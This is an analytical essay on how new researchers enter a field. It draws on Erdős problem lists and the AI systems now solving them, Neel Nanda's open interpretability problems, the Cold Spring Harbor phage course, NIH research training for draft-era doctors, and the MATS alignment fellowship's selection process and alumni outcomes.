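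The paper has also collected thousands of citations, many from researchers who do not work on alignment. These are much weaker evidence of recruitment, because researchers can cite a well-known paper in passing and then write about something else. Machine learning was growing very fast after 2016, so a readable paper by well-known researchers would have collected many citations anyway. The authors' reputations probably helped, as Hilbert's did, and there is no good way to separate that effect from the effect of the suggested experiments.

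The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, tied a research agenda more directly to funding. It published a list of research priorities with an open letter in January 2015. That summer it divided about $7 million among 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The number of applicants suggests that many academics were willing to work on the subject for a grant, but it does not show that they kept working on it afterward. Many winners of targeted biomedical grants did not stay in the field they were funded to study.

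*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses a different kind of reader. Apollo Research compiled the views of 29 authors from 18 organisations for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Sharkey and colleagues asked the field to improve its methods, work out how to apply them to particular goals, and deal with the social and political questions around the work. A researcher already in the field could use the paper to choose a direction, and a funder could use it to write a call for proposals. A beginner would find it harder than the 200 small problems that co-author Neel Nanda had published earlier.

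Everyone who wrote the review was already a contributor, including Stephen Casper, who set the interpretability challenges, and Stefan Heimersheim, who helped solve them. Agreement among so many specialists makes it more likely that the problems are worth working on, but it isn't evidence that anyone new will work on them. The review could still bring in newcomers indirectly if Schmidt Sciences or another funder paid for work on the problems it describes. Someone could test this by checking how many recipients of such grants had never published on interpretability before.

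## Do lists of small open problems get people started?

A research agenda sets out the questions that matter, but newcomers often still have to find a piece they could attempt. An open problem list saves them that search. A good list also rates each problem's difficulty, so that a beginner doesn't spend a month on one that specialists have failed to solve, and marks the problems that someone has already taken.

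A list of open problems helps people with the second of the six steps from bystander to contributor, finding a tractable piece of the problem. It doesn't provide feedback on their first attempt or a job. The problems also have to be the right size. Most of Hilbert's problems were precise but far beyond a beginner.

### Erdős and his rewards

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed well over a thousand problems, mostly about whole numbers, networks and ways of arranging things. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he often promised to pay the first person to solve one. The reward might be $10 or $25, or thousands of dollars for a problem he thought important or difficult.

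Erdős's prize money probably recruited very few people. The Combinatorics Foundation undertakes to honour rewards that Erdős documented in print (*Erdős Problems*), but mathematicians claimed only a handful in the two decades before 2017 (Quanta Magazine, *Cash for Math*, 2017). That may only mean that the remaining prize problems were hard. According to *Prizes and open problems*, on Bar-Ilan University's mathematics site, there is no proof that anyone solved a problem because of Erdős's money, though a prize does draw attention to a question.

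Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who now maintains a database of the problems, treats the reward for each one as a rough measure of its difficulty. A student with a free weekend could use the rewards to skip the $5,000 problems and look at the $25 ones.

Erdős also worked on the problems with his hosts, and more than 500 people wrote papers with him. Someone who solved an Erdős problem in 1970 may have discussed it with him, so the record from his lifetime is weak evidence of how well the problems alone would have drawn people in.

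### A website, then a forum

After Erdős died, his problems were scattered across more than a thousand papers. *About this Website* describes an earlier collection of 170 of his graph theory problems, which began in 2010 as a summer project for students of the mathematician Fan Chung. In 2023 Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a list for his own use and put it online, thinking that perhaps nobody else would look at it. He rewrote problems that Erdős had stated ambiguously and recorded which ones mathematicians had already solved. By September 2026 the site, erdosproblems.com, had 1,217 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

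There is some evidence that saving people the search was enough to get them started. In Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a blog post of December 2025, progress sped up as many people realised that they could solve problems they had not known about. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that many of the problems had never attracted much attention and turned out to be easy. People had left them unsolved because they had not heard of them. (Many had probably stayed obscure because little depended on the answer.)

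Between January 2024 and August 2025, Bloom changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved. Some of those changes only recorded old proofs that somebody had rediscovered, so there were fewer than 111 new solutions.

In August 2025 he added a comment section, which let strangers discuss a problem on its own page. One user was Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and had nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier. In early November he posted progress on Problem 1102, which is about whole numbers with no repeated prime factors. Terence Tao, probably the best-known mathematician alive, claimed to have found a flaw, and the two argued until van Doorn convinced him that the proof was right.

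Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that the site had changed his life, and that he used to struggle with mathematics alone in his room but now gets invited to work with others. He was already interested enough in mathematics to take six months off work for it in 2024. The site gave him feedback and collaborators, which are the fourth step and part of the fifth, and these came more from the comments than from the list. He was the fourth most prolific commenter and the most prolific was a software engineer, so two of the top four did not earn their living as mathematicians.

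Bloom also lets visitors mark a problem as tractable, say that they are working on it, or ask for collaborators. In a December 2025 copy of Bloom's *Erdős Problem #143*, all of these fields were empty.

### The AI solvers

The comment section's effect on the number of solutions is hard to judge because AI systems became good at mathematics at almost the same time. They first contributed by searching the literature. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that it had found published solutions. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". Still, according to Scientific American, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the solved column by early 2026, mostly by finding solutions that were already published.

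New solutions followed, at first mostly from hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots. Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, began giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On Christmas morning they announced a solution to Problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. By 4 January they had a solution to Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. In May they co-authored a paper with Tao and others that solved the more important Problem 1196.

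AI therefore let a list reach people who could not have solved its entries alone, though it is less clear that AI made them contributors. Price says he does not understand enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets, and he relied on Barreto to find mathematicians who would. Bloom complains of 100-to-200-page papers that an AI system wrote and checked and that no human has read or will read. When anyone can produce a proposed solution, a newcomer's work is useful only if an expert has time to look at it, and there are few such experts. A computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches Erdős's question.

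The most important AI solution came from a company. The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with a spacing of 1 has 180 such pairs. A large grid with a spacing of 1/5 does better. Because 3² + 4² = 5², two points that are three steps apart in one direction and four in the other are now also one unit apart, so a point far from the edge has 12 partners instead of four. Erdős found that refinements of this trick give slightly more than a fixed number of pairs per point, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In symbols, for any ε > 0, however small, the number of pairs u(n) should satisfy

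u(n) ≤ n^(1+ε)

once n is large enough. Mathematicians generally believed him. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that break this limit, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. OpenAI came across the disproof while evaluating the model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).

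The disproof created work for specialists. Nine mathematicians streamlined it in a companion paper, others improved the result within weeks, and Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. But it seems unlikely to have got beginners started, since even following the argument takes a good deal of number theory.

### Two hundred problems in interpretability

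Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* was much more deliberate about recruitment. Neel Nanda, who had already worked in interpretability for some time, published it as a series of posts from December 2022, mainly for people new to the field. He rated the problems by difficulty:

- A: a good beginner's problem, taking a few days to two weeks after some preparation
- B: approachable for beginners, but likely to take at least several weeks
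- C: harder or vaguer, and perhaps two or three months' work for an intern
- D: an ambitious idea that still needs planning

One of the A problems is to train a very small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to sort lists of a fixed length, and then work out how it does so. Beginners can generate as much training data as they need, and they can test their explanation by deleting the parts of the network they think are irrelevant and checking that it still sorts correctly. Another problem involves GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Researchers had traced which parts of it were responsible for continuing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is to see whether other small models use the same parts, and Nanda pointed out that people could copy most of the original code.

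A reader put the 200 problems into a public spreadsheet, with one column for existing work and another for people who had started. In July 2023 only 12 of them had existing work, according to *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a question on a play-money prediction market.

A copy of the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* from 26 September 2025 covers the first 98 problems. Eighteen of them have links to work. Two more are ambiguous, because one has only the word "Code" and the other has a repository next to the name of someone who had signed up. The higher figures in the table include these two.

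| Nanda's rating | Problems | With linked work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 8 or 9 |
| A–B or A–C | 5 | 0 |
| Everything harder | 80 | 10 or 11 |
| Total | 98 | 18 to 20 |

About a fifth of the problems have linked work, including more than 60% of those rated a plain A but only about one in eight of the harder ones. Nanda's difficulty ratings seem to have been a decent guide to what people could finish.

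These figures could be too low, because reporting is voluntary and an empty cell may only mean that nobody filled it in. They could also overstate the list's influence. One explanation of how transformers add numbers counts towards two problems. The paper listed beside the question of how models recall facts came from researchers at Google, who probably didn't need a beginner's list to think of it. Some other links lead to partial answers, or to a paper that "may" deal with the question.

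The spreadsheet also lists eight problems with somebody's name beside them but no linked result, so some people may have started and then stopped. Seven of these entries have dates, all more than four months before the copy and the earliest more than two years before it. The spreadsheet doesn't show whether these people gave up, got stuck or forgot to update it. Several other entries came from students, including one who wanted to use a problem for a bachelor's thesis and another who chose one for a course project. The list may have given these students a topic for work they had to do anyway.

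### What people chose

People's choices suggest that a clear finishing point matters as much as low difficulty. Seven of the A problems are listed under "Beginner problems", and each asks how a small network does one exact task, such as sorting a list or finding the larger of two numbers. Five of the seven have linked work. Four other entries invite readers to "choose your own adventure" by looking for something interesting themselves, and none of these has linked work. People who did invent their own problem may not have thought to report it there, but beginners who want a list presumably want to be given a specific problem.

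None of the first 23 problems has linked work, even though Nanda had prepared the ground for them. These problems are about toy language models, which are very small networks trained on ordinary text. Nanda had released models for people to study, software for examining them, and a website showing which text most strongly activates each neuron. He had also argued that this work would teach the field something useful.

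This isn't simply because those problems were harder. Sixteen of them are rated plain B, the same rating as 11 problems about exact tasks, such as adding five-digit numbers, and four of those 11 have linked work. The numbers are small, and some of that work came from researchers who may never have seen the list. But "look for evidence of composition" is much vaguer than "explain how this network adds", and a beginner would find it harder to know when they had finished.

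### How the list aged

In July 2024 Nanda added a note that the series was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. For example, it did not discuss sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's activity into many simpler features, which he considered one of the more interesting areas at the time. He hoped to write a second version one day. Even a prompt update would have dated quickly, because in March 2025 his own team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results.

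The list had been reliable for about a year and a half, whereas some of Erdős's problems have lasted decades. An interpretability problem often depends on the current method or on a model that people still care about, while an unsolved question about prime numbers stays just as interesting when someone invents a better method.

At least five people signed up for problems on the old list after Nanda's warning, the last in May 2025. One chose five-digit addition, although the spreadsheet already linked to an explanation of it. This did no harm as practice, but anyone hoping to contribute something new would have wasted their time. An abandoned list can still prompt bystanders to make a first attempt, but it may lead them to problems that have already been solved.

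### Which part did the work?

Nanda gave readers more than a list of problems. He opened the series with a guide to getting started and wrote a long glossary of the field's terms. He had also written TransformerLens, a software library that lets a user load a language model and inspect or change what happens inside it with a few lines of code. He pointed readers to online chat groups and told them to be happy if a project failed but they had learned something.

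Some people got started without the list. Apart Research, which runs weekend research events on AI safety, held an interpretability hackathon in November 2022, a month before the list appeared. About 70 people took part and submitted 25 projects. Nanda was involved in that too, so they did have beginner's material and somebody to ask. A hackathon also gives people a deadline, teammates and judges, which a list does not. Some of the linked work on at least two of the 18 problems that have any came from hackathons. One of these problems is about continuing sequences such as "1 2 3 4", and the other is about choosing the right pronoun.

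The software may have mattered more than any one problem. Like the ready-made plasmids that seemed to make geneticists more likely to feature an obscure gene, it let people start immediately. But the software was evidently not enough by itself, since the toy language models came with it too and nobody reported any results on them. A ready tool combined with an exact task seems to have worked.

Nanda thought that good research is especially hard to learn without mentorship, and he warned readers that he had limited time to help. Interpretability was also growing quickly in 2023, as language models became famous, so some of the people who used his list would have entered the field without it. The spreadsheet records which problems people worked on, but not whether they had worked on interpretability before or continued afterwards, and no one appears to have followed up with them.

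A hackathon organiser could test, with little extra effort, whether a list of problems helps people get started. The organiser would give every team the same software and tutorials, and give half of the teams, chosen by lot, a list of problems as well. They could then compare how many teams in each half finished a project, and how many of their members were still doing interpretability a year later. If the two halves did equally well, the list mostly saved people searching they could have done themselves.

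### When AI can take the easy entries

Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear up the more obscure Erdős problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". AI is now clearing up the obscure ones quickly, which may be good for mathematics but leaves beginners with less to attempt. In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that its AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. AI is also solving harder problems. In August Bloom selected 68 of the most difficult and interesting open Erdős problems for Epoch AI. In the first test, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them on a budget of $300 per problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October.

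Many of those came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published results on open problems from across mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems that the company gave its model. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

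Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 645 of 1,221 Erdős problems as unresolved on 17 October. But two useful features of a list, difficulty ratings and notes that somebody is working on a problem, no longer work very well. Difficulty ratings show beginners how hard problems are for people, and Tao (2026) points out that no clear boundary separates the problems AI can solve from those it can't. A note that somebody is working on a problem used to keep others away, but Tao says even a rumour of this can now set off a great deal of AI-powered effort to solve it first. He worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising problems, which would leave lists short of good new entries.

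Some experts have already lost interest. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because there was no longer any point. Beginners may have even more to lose, since solving a problem was a way to prove their ability without a good degree or famous teachers. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that mathematics departments should no longer treat papers alone as decisive when hiring, and should give more weight to talks, discussion and oral examinations. An outsider can post a proof on a website, but getting invited to give a talk is much harder.

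Van Doorn's experience is a reason to doubt that recruitment will stop. He thinks AI systems are clearly better at mathematics than he is, but he still enjoys simplifying and generalising what they produce. He compares it to playing the piano, which people do even though a machine could play better. But he was already attached to mathematics and to the people on the site. Someone choosing a hobby or a subject for the first time might not see the appeal.

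Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, announced a collection of open problems in applied mathematics with a competition that tries to reward something other than being first. It accepts papers and short videos that explain solutions. One strand is for people who have not finished a first degree and another is for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and entries close on 1 January 2027. Explaining a solution gives beginners something useful to do after an AI system has found a proof, and it may teach them more than asking a chatbot for another proof.

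Nanda's easiest problems should keep their value despite AI better than Erdős's, because hardly anyone needs to know how a tiny network sorts a list. Their value was mostly in the practice, which a student misses by asking an AI agent for the answer. But calling them open problems added some appeal, since a beginner could hope to be the first person to understand something. Without that hope they become textbook exercises, which are good for learning but produce nothing that others in the field can use. The problems left for people may be the vague ones, where someone first has to decide what is worth asking, and Nanda's readers mostly left those alone.

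## How did a summer course turn physicists into molecular biologists?

Nanda warned readers of his list that good research is hard to learn without a mentor. A course can give a group of newcomers a teacher for a few weeks. One of the best-known examples, which helped to start molecular biology, was a course on bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

At the end of 1940 Max Delbrück, a German physicist working in the United States, met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who was studying phages in New York. Scientists had known about phages for 25 years, but Luria later said that he and Delbrück were probably the only two people interested in them as a way into molecular biology. William Hayes records the remark in *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group*, a chapter of his memoir of Delbrück (National Academy of Sciences, 1993). In June 1953, 272 scientists crammed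 into a lecture hall at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, for a symposium on viruses that was mostly about phages (Cobb 2013).

Phages interested the two men because they reproduce simply. A single particle, made of protein and nucleic acid, infects a bacterium, and about half an hour later the bacterium bursts and releases a hundred or more copies. Anyone who could explain this copying would learn a great deal about genes, whose chemical make-up nobody knew in 1940.

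Delbrück had been a bystander himself. In the memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, Hayes (1993) traces Delbrück's interest in biology to the physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr suspected that one could study an organism as a living thing or as a collection of molecules but not as both at once, much as physicists describe light either as waves or as particles. In 1937 Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to learn the genetics of fruit flies, but he could not follow the jargon. After missing a seminar on phages by the biologist Emory Ellis, he went to ask Ellis about it. Ellis showed him simple equipment and results visible to the naked eye.

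### Three weeks at Cold Spring Harbor

Delbrück and Luria experimented together at Cold Spring Harbor in the summer of 1941. Delbrück went back nearly every year and began teaching a course there in 1945. According to the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945), phage work had aroused some interest among biologists, but very few people knew the techniques well.

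The course lasted three weeks. Students did experiments on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and discussed the results on the days between. Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions.

They needed the mathematics because they had to count phages without seeing them. If a student spreads phages over a layer of bacteria, each one starts a chain of infections that leaves a clear spot, called a plaque. A stock may contain billions of phages, so the student dilutes it, counts the plaques and multiplies back up. Exponential functions come in because phages land on bacteria at random. If there are on average m phages for each bacterium, the proportion of bacteria that none of them reaches is

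P(0) = e^(−m)

With one phage for every ten bacteria (m = 0.1), about 90.5% of the bacteria receive none, 9% receive exactly one and only 0.5% receive more, so nearly every infected bacterium has a single phage in it. With three phages for each bacterium, only 5% receive none and about 80% receive at least two. The students did both kinds of experiment because a bacterium with several phages behaves differently from a bacterium with one.

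Their main exercise was the one-step growth experiment. They infected bacteria and counted plaques at intervals. At first each infected bacterium makes one plaque, however many phages are growing inside it. When the bacteria burst, every released phage makes its own plaque, so the count rises sharply. If the count goes from 50 to 5,000, each bacterium has released about 100 phages, and the timing of the jump shows how long the phages took to grow.

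Six people took the first course, including a professor of bacteriology and a graduate student in chemistry. Several stayed for much of the summer to do small research projects. The class grew to 12 in 1946 and 15 in 1947. The 1947 class list includes Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1947).

### Who stayed?

The course ran every summer for 26 years. In the chapter *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses*, Hayes says that well over 400 students took it. Of the 130 or so who took one of the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists.

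The laboratory's class lists make it possible to see who some of them were. The table gives examples from the first five years.

| Year | Students | Taught by | Went on with phages or bacterial genetics | Worked mainly on something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | Delbrück | Rollin Hotchkiss | Thorbjörn Sigurgeirsson (physics) |
| 1946 | 12 | Delbrück | Mark Adams, Seymour Cohen | Hans Gaffron (photosynthesis) |
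| 1947 | 15 | Adams and Delbrück | Aaron Novick, Leo Szilard | Philip Morrison (astrophysics) |
| 1948 | 14 | Adams | Seymour Benzer, Gunther Stent | Harold Meryman (freezing blood and tissue) |
| 1949 | 14 | Adams | Norton Zinder, Giuseppe Bertani | Jan Mohr (human genetics) |

Benzer, the clearest case of a physicist who changed fields, came from the physics department at Purdue University and later used a phage to show that a gene has many parts that can mutate separately. Szilard and Novick spent the rest of the summer of 1947 crossing two kinds of phage, without a clear result. They kept going and later invented the chemostat, a device for growing bacteria at a steady rate.

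Sigurgeirsson spent his summer testing whether a desk-sized electron microscope could photograph phages. At most 5% of the pictures were usable. He went back to physics in Iceland, where he is remembered for proposing to spray seawater on the lava that threatened the town of Heimaey in 1973.

A quarter is a high rate for three weeks of teaching, but many students had already chosen the subject. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1948) counted 30 active researchers with doctorates among the first 47 students. Four of the 14 students in 1949 already worked for the Carnegie Institution, whose genetics department was next door, so for them the course was partly staff training. The 1948 report gives Stent's address as the University of Illinois in the class list but as Caltech, where Delbrück then worked, in Stent's account of his summer research, so he may have arranged to join Delbrück before he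 took the course. Hayes concludes only that the students' initial interest "must at least have been confirmed".

No record survives of who failed the test or of what happened to people who received the advertisement but did not apply, so the students have no comparison group. But the field was tiny. Eight people came to the first phage meeting, which Delbrück held in 1947. Even if 20 of the 30 would have taken up phage research anyway, the other ten would have been a large addition.

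### Why newcomers could start quickly

A newcomer to phages could get results within a day. Fruit flies, the geneticists' usual subject, take about ten days to produce a new generation, so three weeks would have covered only two generations. Nine laboratory sessions were enough to teach most of the basic methods of phage research, and the equipment was ordinary. In 1947 the laboratory bought an incubator, a water bath and a good deal of glassware for the course. Students in 1946 worked in pairs to save materials, and the Long Island Biological Association (1946) found that this helped because they taught each other.

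Newcomers could also compare their results with everyone else's. Until 1944 most phage researchers used strains they had isolated themselves, so two laboratories might have disagreed only because they were studying different viruses. Delbrück negotiated the "phage treaty", under which researchers concentrated on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of bacteria.

Phyllis Margaretten, the chemistry student in the first class, worked outside the treaty for the rest of the summer, studying a new phage from a sample of faeces. It made no plaques without salt and often needed twice the usual amount of nutrient broth. She had trouble growing enough of it to study, and by the end she had learned little about its other properties. Someone who started with T2 could avoid these problems and build on other people's measurements.

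The course changed as the field did. Adams, who had taken the course in 1946 and took over most of the teaching, added experiments nearly every year. In 1949 the students studied how visible light revives phages that ultraviolet light has inactivated. Albert Kelner, who took the course in 1947, had recently discovered the same effect in other microbes.

Students also had a reason to come back. The phage meeting moved to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and took place there every year until 1981, eventually with hundreds of participants. Many researchers spent whole summers at the laboratory. In a report by Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1969), the director described its annual symposium as in effect the professional meeting for molecular biologists, and those who missed it could come to the phage meeting or lecture to the students. The chance to return probably did more to keep students in the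 field than anything in the three weeks of teaching, because those who went home to departments with no interest in phages could meet the field's leading people again the next summer.

### How much was due to Delbrück?

Delbrück had great influence over the people around him. His usual response to a new result was "I don't believe a word of it". According to *Delbruck*, an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, he sometimes took colleagues to the institute's marine laboratory, locked them in with paper and pencils and told them to write up their work. His wife Manny typed the drafts, the colleagues criticised one another's, and after three days each had a finished paper. Newcomers to most fields get much less feedback.

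He also insisted that people tell each other what they were doing and not care who got the credit, a habit he copied from Bohr's circle in Copenhagen. This openness must have made it easier for a beginner to find out which questions were still open.

However, the course did not depend on his teaching it. He was the main instructor for only the first three years, and in 1949 he did not come to Cold Spring Harbor because his wife was expecting a child. Zinder and Bertani took the course that summer. Zinder later helped discover that phages can carry genes from one bacterium to another.

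Delbrück may have mattered more as an employer. He became a professor at Caltech in 1947 and quickly recruited from both physics and biology. Stent and Benzer both worked there. The Pasteur Institute in Paris became a second centre, and the Carnegie Institution hired Alfred Hershey, one of the group's founders, in 1950. A physicist who enjoyed the course could therefore find a paid position in the field, the last of the six steps from bystander to contributor. Without those jobs, the three-week course might not have led to a career.

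### Would the physicists have come anyway?

Some physicists were looking for a new subject after the war. Szilard, Novick and Morrison, all in the class of 1947, had worked on the atomic bomb. This would explain why they were willing to spend a summer on something else, but not why they chose phages. Morrison went back to physics afterwards.

Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* gave them a more specific reason. Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, published it towards the end of the war. He based much of it on a 1935 paper in which Delbrück argued that genes are unusually stable molecules. Schrödinger suggested that studying heredity might reveal new laws of physics. In *Return to Caltech*, another chapter of the memoir, Hayes writes that the book probably motivated many of the physicists. About as many of the early recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology.

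The physicists found no new laws, and ordinary chemistry turned out to explain heredity, but their work was still useful. The book gave its readers a reason to care about genes, and the course gave them experiments to do, which the book had not. Fewer physicists would have taken the course if nobody had read the book. Because the two appeared within about a year of each other, their effects cannot be separated by looking at when people entered the field.

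Foundation money helped too, mainly by keeping Delbrück in biology. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for his stay with Bohr and his move to Caltech. When he took a job teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in 1940, the foundation paid half his salary on condition that he could spend half his time on biological research. Sigurgeirsson and at least two later students were Rockefeller fellows. The course must have cost very little by comparison. The laboratory's accounts for 1946 list $330 received and $122.62 spent on a "summer course", though this could refer to its nature classes for local children.

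Other people came to phages without the course. In 1943, before it existed, Luria and Delbrück published an experiment on how bacteria become resistant to a phage. If contact with the phage makes a few bacteria resistant, separate cultures should have similar numbers of resistant bacteria, apart from chance differences in sampling. If resistance comes from random mutations before contact, the numbers should vary widely, because the earlier a mutation occurs, the more descendants it leaves. Luria found wide variation, which was strong evidence that bacteria have genes.

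In the Exploratorium's *Evelyn Witkin Reflects on Cold Spring Harbor's Golden Age*, the geneticist Evelyn Witkin says she read the paper as a graduate student at Columbia University and went to Cold Spring Harbor because of it. Hershey joined after Delbrück invited him to visit and Luria gave a seminar at his university. James Watson, who with Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, learned about phages as Luria's doctoral student and is not on any of the first five class lists. Engineering and Science exaggerates when it calls the course a "sine qua non" for being considered a phage biologist.

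Gordon Lark's case shows how much could depend on one person's advice. Lark was a student at the University of Chicago in 1949 when Szilard told him to take either the phage course or a microbiology course in Pacific Grove, California. Lark (2015) recalled in an oral history that he wrote to Cold Spring Harbor to ask for work to cover the tuition, and at eighteen he washed dishes for the phage course. He later became a professor of biology. The course may well have set his direction, but if Adams had not had work for him, Lark might have taken the California course instead.

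The best case for the course is that it helped people who were already curious about genes enter the field faster. A biochemist or physicist could have learned the methods by spending months in Luria's or Delbrück's laboratory, but only a few people could do that each year. The course took about 15 people at a time for three weeks in the summer, so they could try the work before committing to it, without changing jobs.

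Even a good course can go out of date. In its director's report, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) claimed that many of the most distinguished investigators had taken its summer courses before their famous discoveries, but questioned whether the current courses were still worthwhile. The phage course ended soon afterwards. According to Johnston's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, a course called Advanced Bacterial Genetics replaced it.

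### Doctors and the Vietnam draft

Better evidence that early training can change careers comes from medicine. During the Vietnam War the United States drafted young doctors, but they could serve in the Public Health Service instead. One way to do this was to join the NIH's Associate Training Programs, where doctors spent two or three years doing research under the agency's scientists. Applications surged, and the participants became known as "Yellow Berets".

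Many applicants had a strong reason to apply that was unrelated to a love of research. This is useful for studying recruitment, because a programme that attracts only enthusiasts can show little about its effect on bystanders.

Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, followed 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975. Of these, 1,929 entered the programme and 1,146 did not. All of them had passed a first screening on paper and gone to the NIH for interviews, so the comparison is between people whom the NIH had already judged promising.

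Azoulay and colleagues also compared participants with rejected applicants who had similar records. They followed both groups' publications, citations, patents and NIH grants through 2017, when the youngest was 65. Participants were twice as likely to choose a research-focused job after their training, and much less likely to switch to purely clinical work later. They published more, won more grants, were cited more and trained more people who became successful researchers.

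The programme also seems to have influenced what kind of research participants did. They tended to keep the NIH's style of moving between patients and the laboratory for the rest of their careers. This makes it harder to attribute the whole result to the interviewers' skill at choosing talented people. A good interviewer might pick people who were going to do research anyway, but is less likely to have picked people who were going to do it in the NIH's way.

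The result depends on how the NIH chose among the interviewed applicants. If the interviewers chose almost at random, there would be hardly any selection effect. Oral histories suggest that the final choice depended more on chance in the interview than on hidden signs of research ability, according to the NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), a summary of the study. But those accounts came from NIH officials and former participants. Interviewers must at least have tried to choose the keener candidates, and matching people on their records cannot fully correct for keenness.

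Some rejected applicants presumably served as military doctors instead, which would have taken them away from research when they were choosing a career. Part of the gap may therefore come from the harm of two years of military service rather than the benefit of two years at the NIH. A programme whose applicants would otherwise take ordinary jobs or university places might have a smaller effect.

The study still gives good reason to think that a fairly short period of intensive research can set the direction of a career for decades, at least for people who have not done research before. It is weaker evidence that a three-week course can do the same. NIH trainees had a salary and two or three years of supervision, and they were entering medical research in general, which was not a neglected field. Many of the phage students already had doctorates and laboratories. Alignment fellowships usually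 last a few months, so they fall between the two.

Azoulay and colleagues did not test which parts of the programme mattered. They suspect that participants gained from the skills they learned and the network they formed with one another and their instructors. The phage group also had both, but its students had to return to Cold Spring Harbor each summer to keep up the network, while the NIH trainees worked alongside one another for years.

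## Do alignment training programmes create researchers or select them?

Organisers in AI safety have set up courses, camps and fellowships for newcomers, much as the phage group did but with far more money. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters puts spending so far at $70 million or more. Many graduates go on to work in the field, but most programmes reject most applicants, so some of this success may come from selection rather than training.

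MATS is the largest alignment fellowship to have published what became of its graduates.

### How MATS chooses and trains people

In summer 2026 MATS offered 12 weeks of research in Berkeley, London or remotely, under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Fellows received a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and help from a research manager. About three-quarters usually stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The autumn programme lasted only 10 weeks, as MATS moved to three programmes a year.

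About 2,200 people applied for the summer programme, and MATS made about 120 offers, according to an analysis of its selection process by MATS (2026). An AI model screened out people who clearly fell short and scored the rest. The top 600 or so could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. For applicants who hoped to run experiments, MATS calculated the score as

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

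It then reduced the research score of applicants whose experience did not match the projects they had applied for. A close match kept full marks, a neighbouring subject kept 85% and a distant one kept 60%. An applicant with 80 out of 100 on every part would score 80 overall with a close match and 64 with a distant one.

The discount is a sensible way to find people who will do well quickly, since researchers tend to do badly at first when they move to a distant field. But it also works against bystanders from other fields. Sam Marks, the pure mathematician who won an ELK prize and joined MATS in 2022, would probably have scored lower under it.

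### What alumni told MATS

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% working independently.

Judging by the response rate, about 85 people did not reply. The true share would be about 36% if none of them worked on alignment and about 90% if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so 78% is more likely to be too high than too low.

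Independent research is also less secure than a job. One alumnus called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful to continue.

MATS also asked whether alumni would have published without the programme, and 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. That must be 78% of the alumni who had published, since only 68% had. MATS combined the two answers, so we can't tell how many people chose "possibly". The question also makes it easy for a programme to get a good result, because a paper written with a MATS mentor would not exist without MATS, but its author might have written a different one elsewhere. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post.

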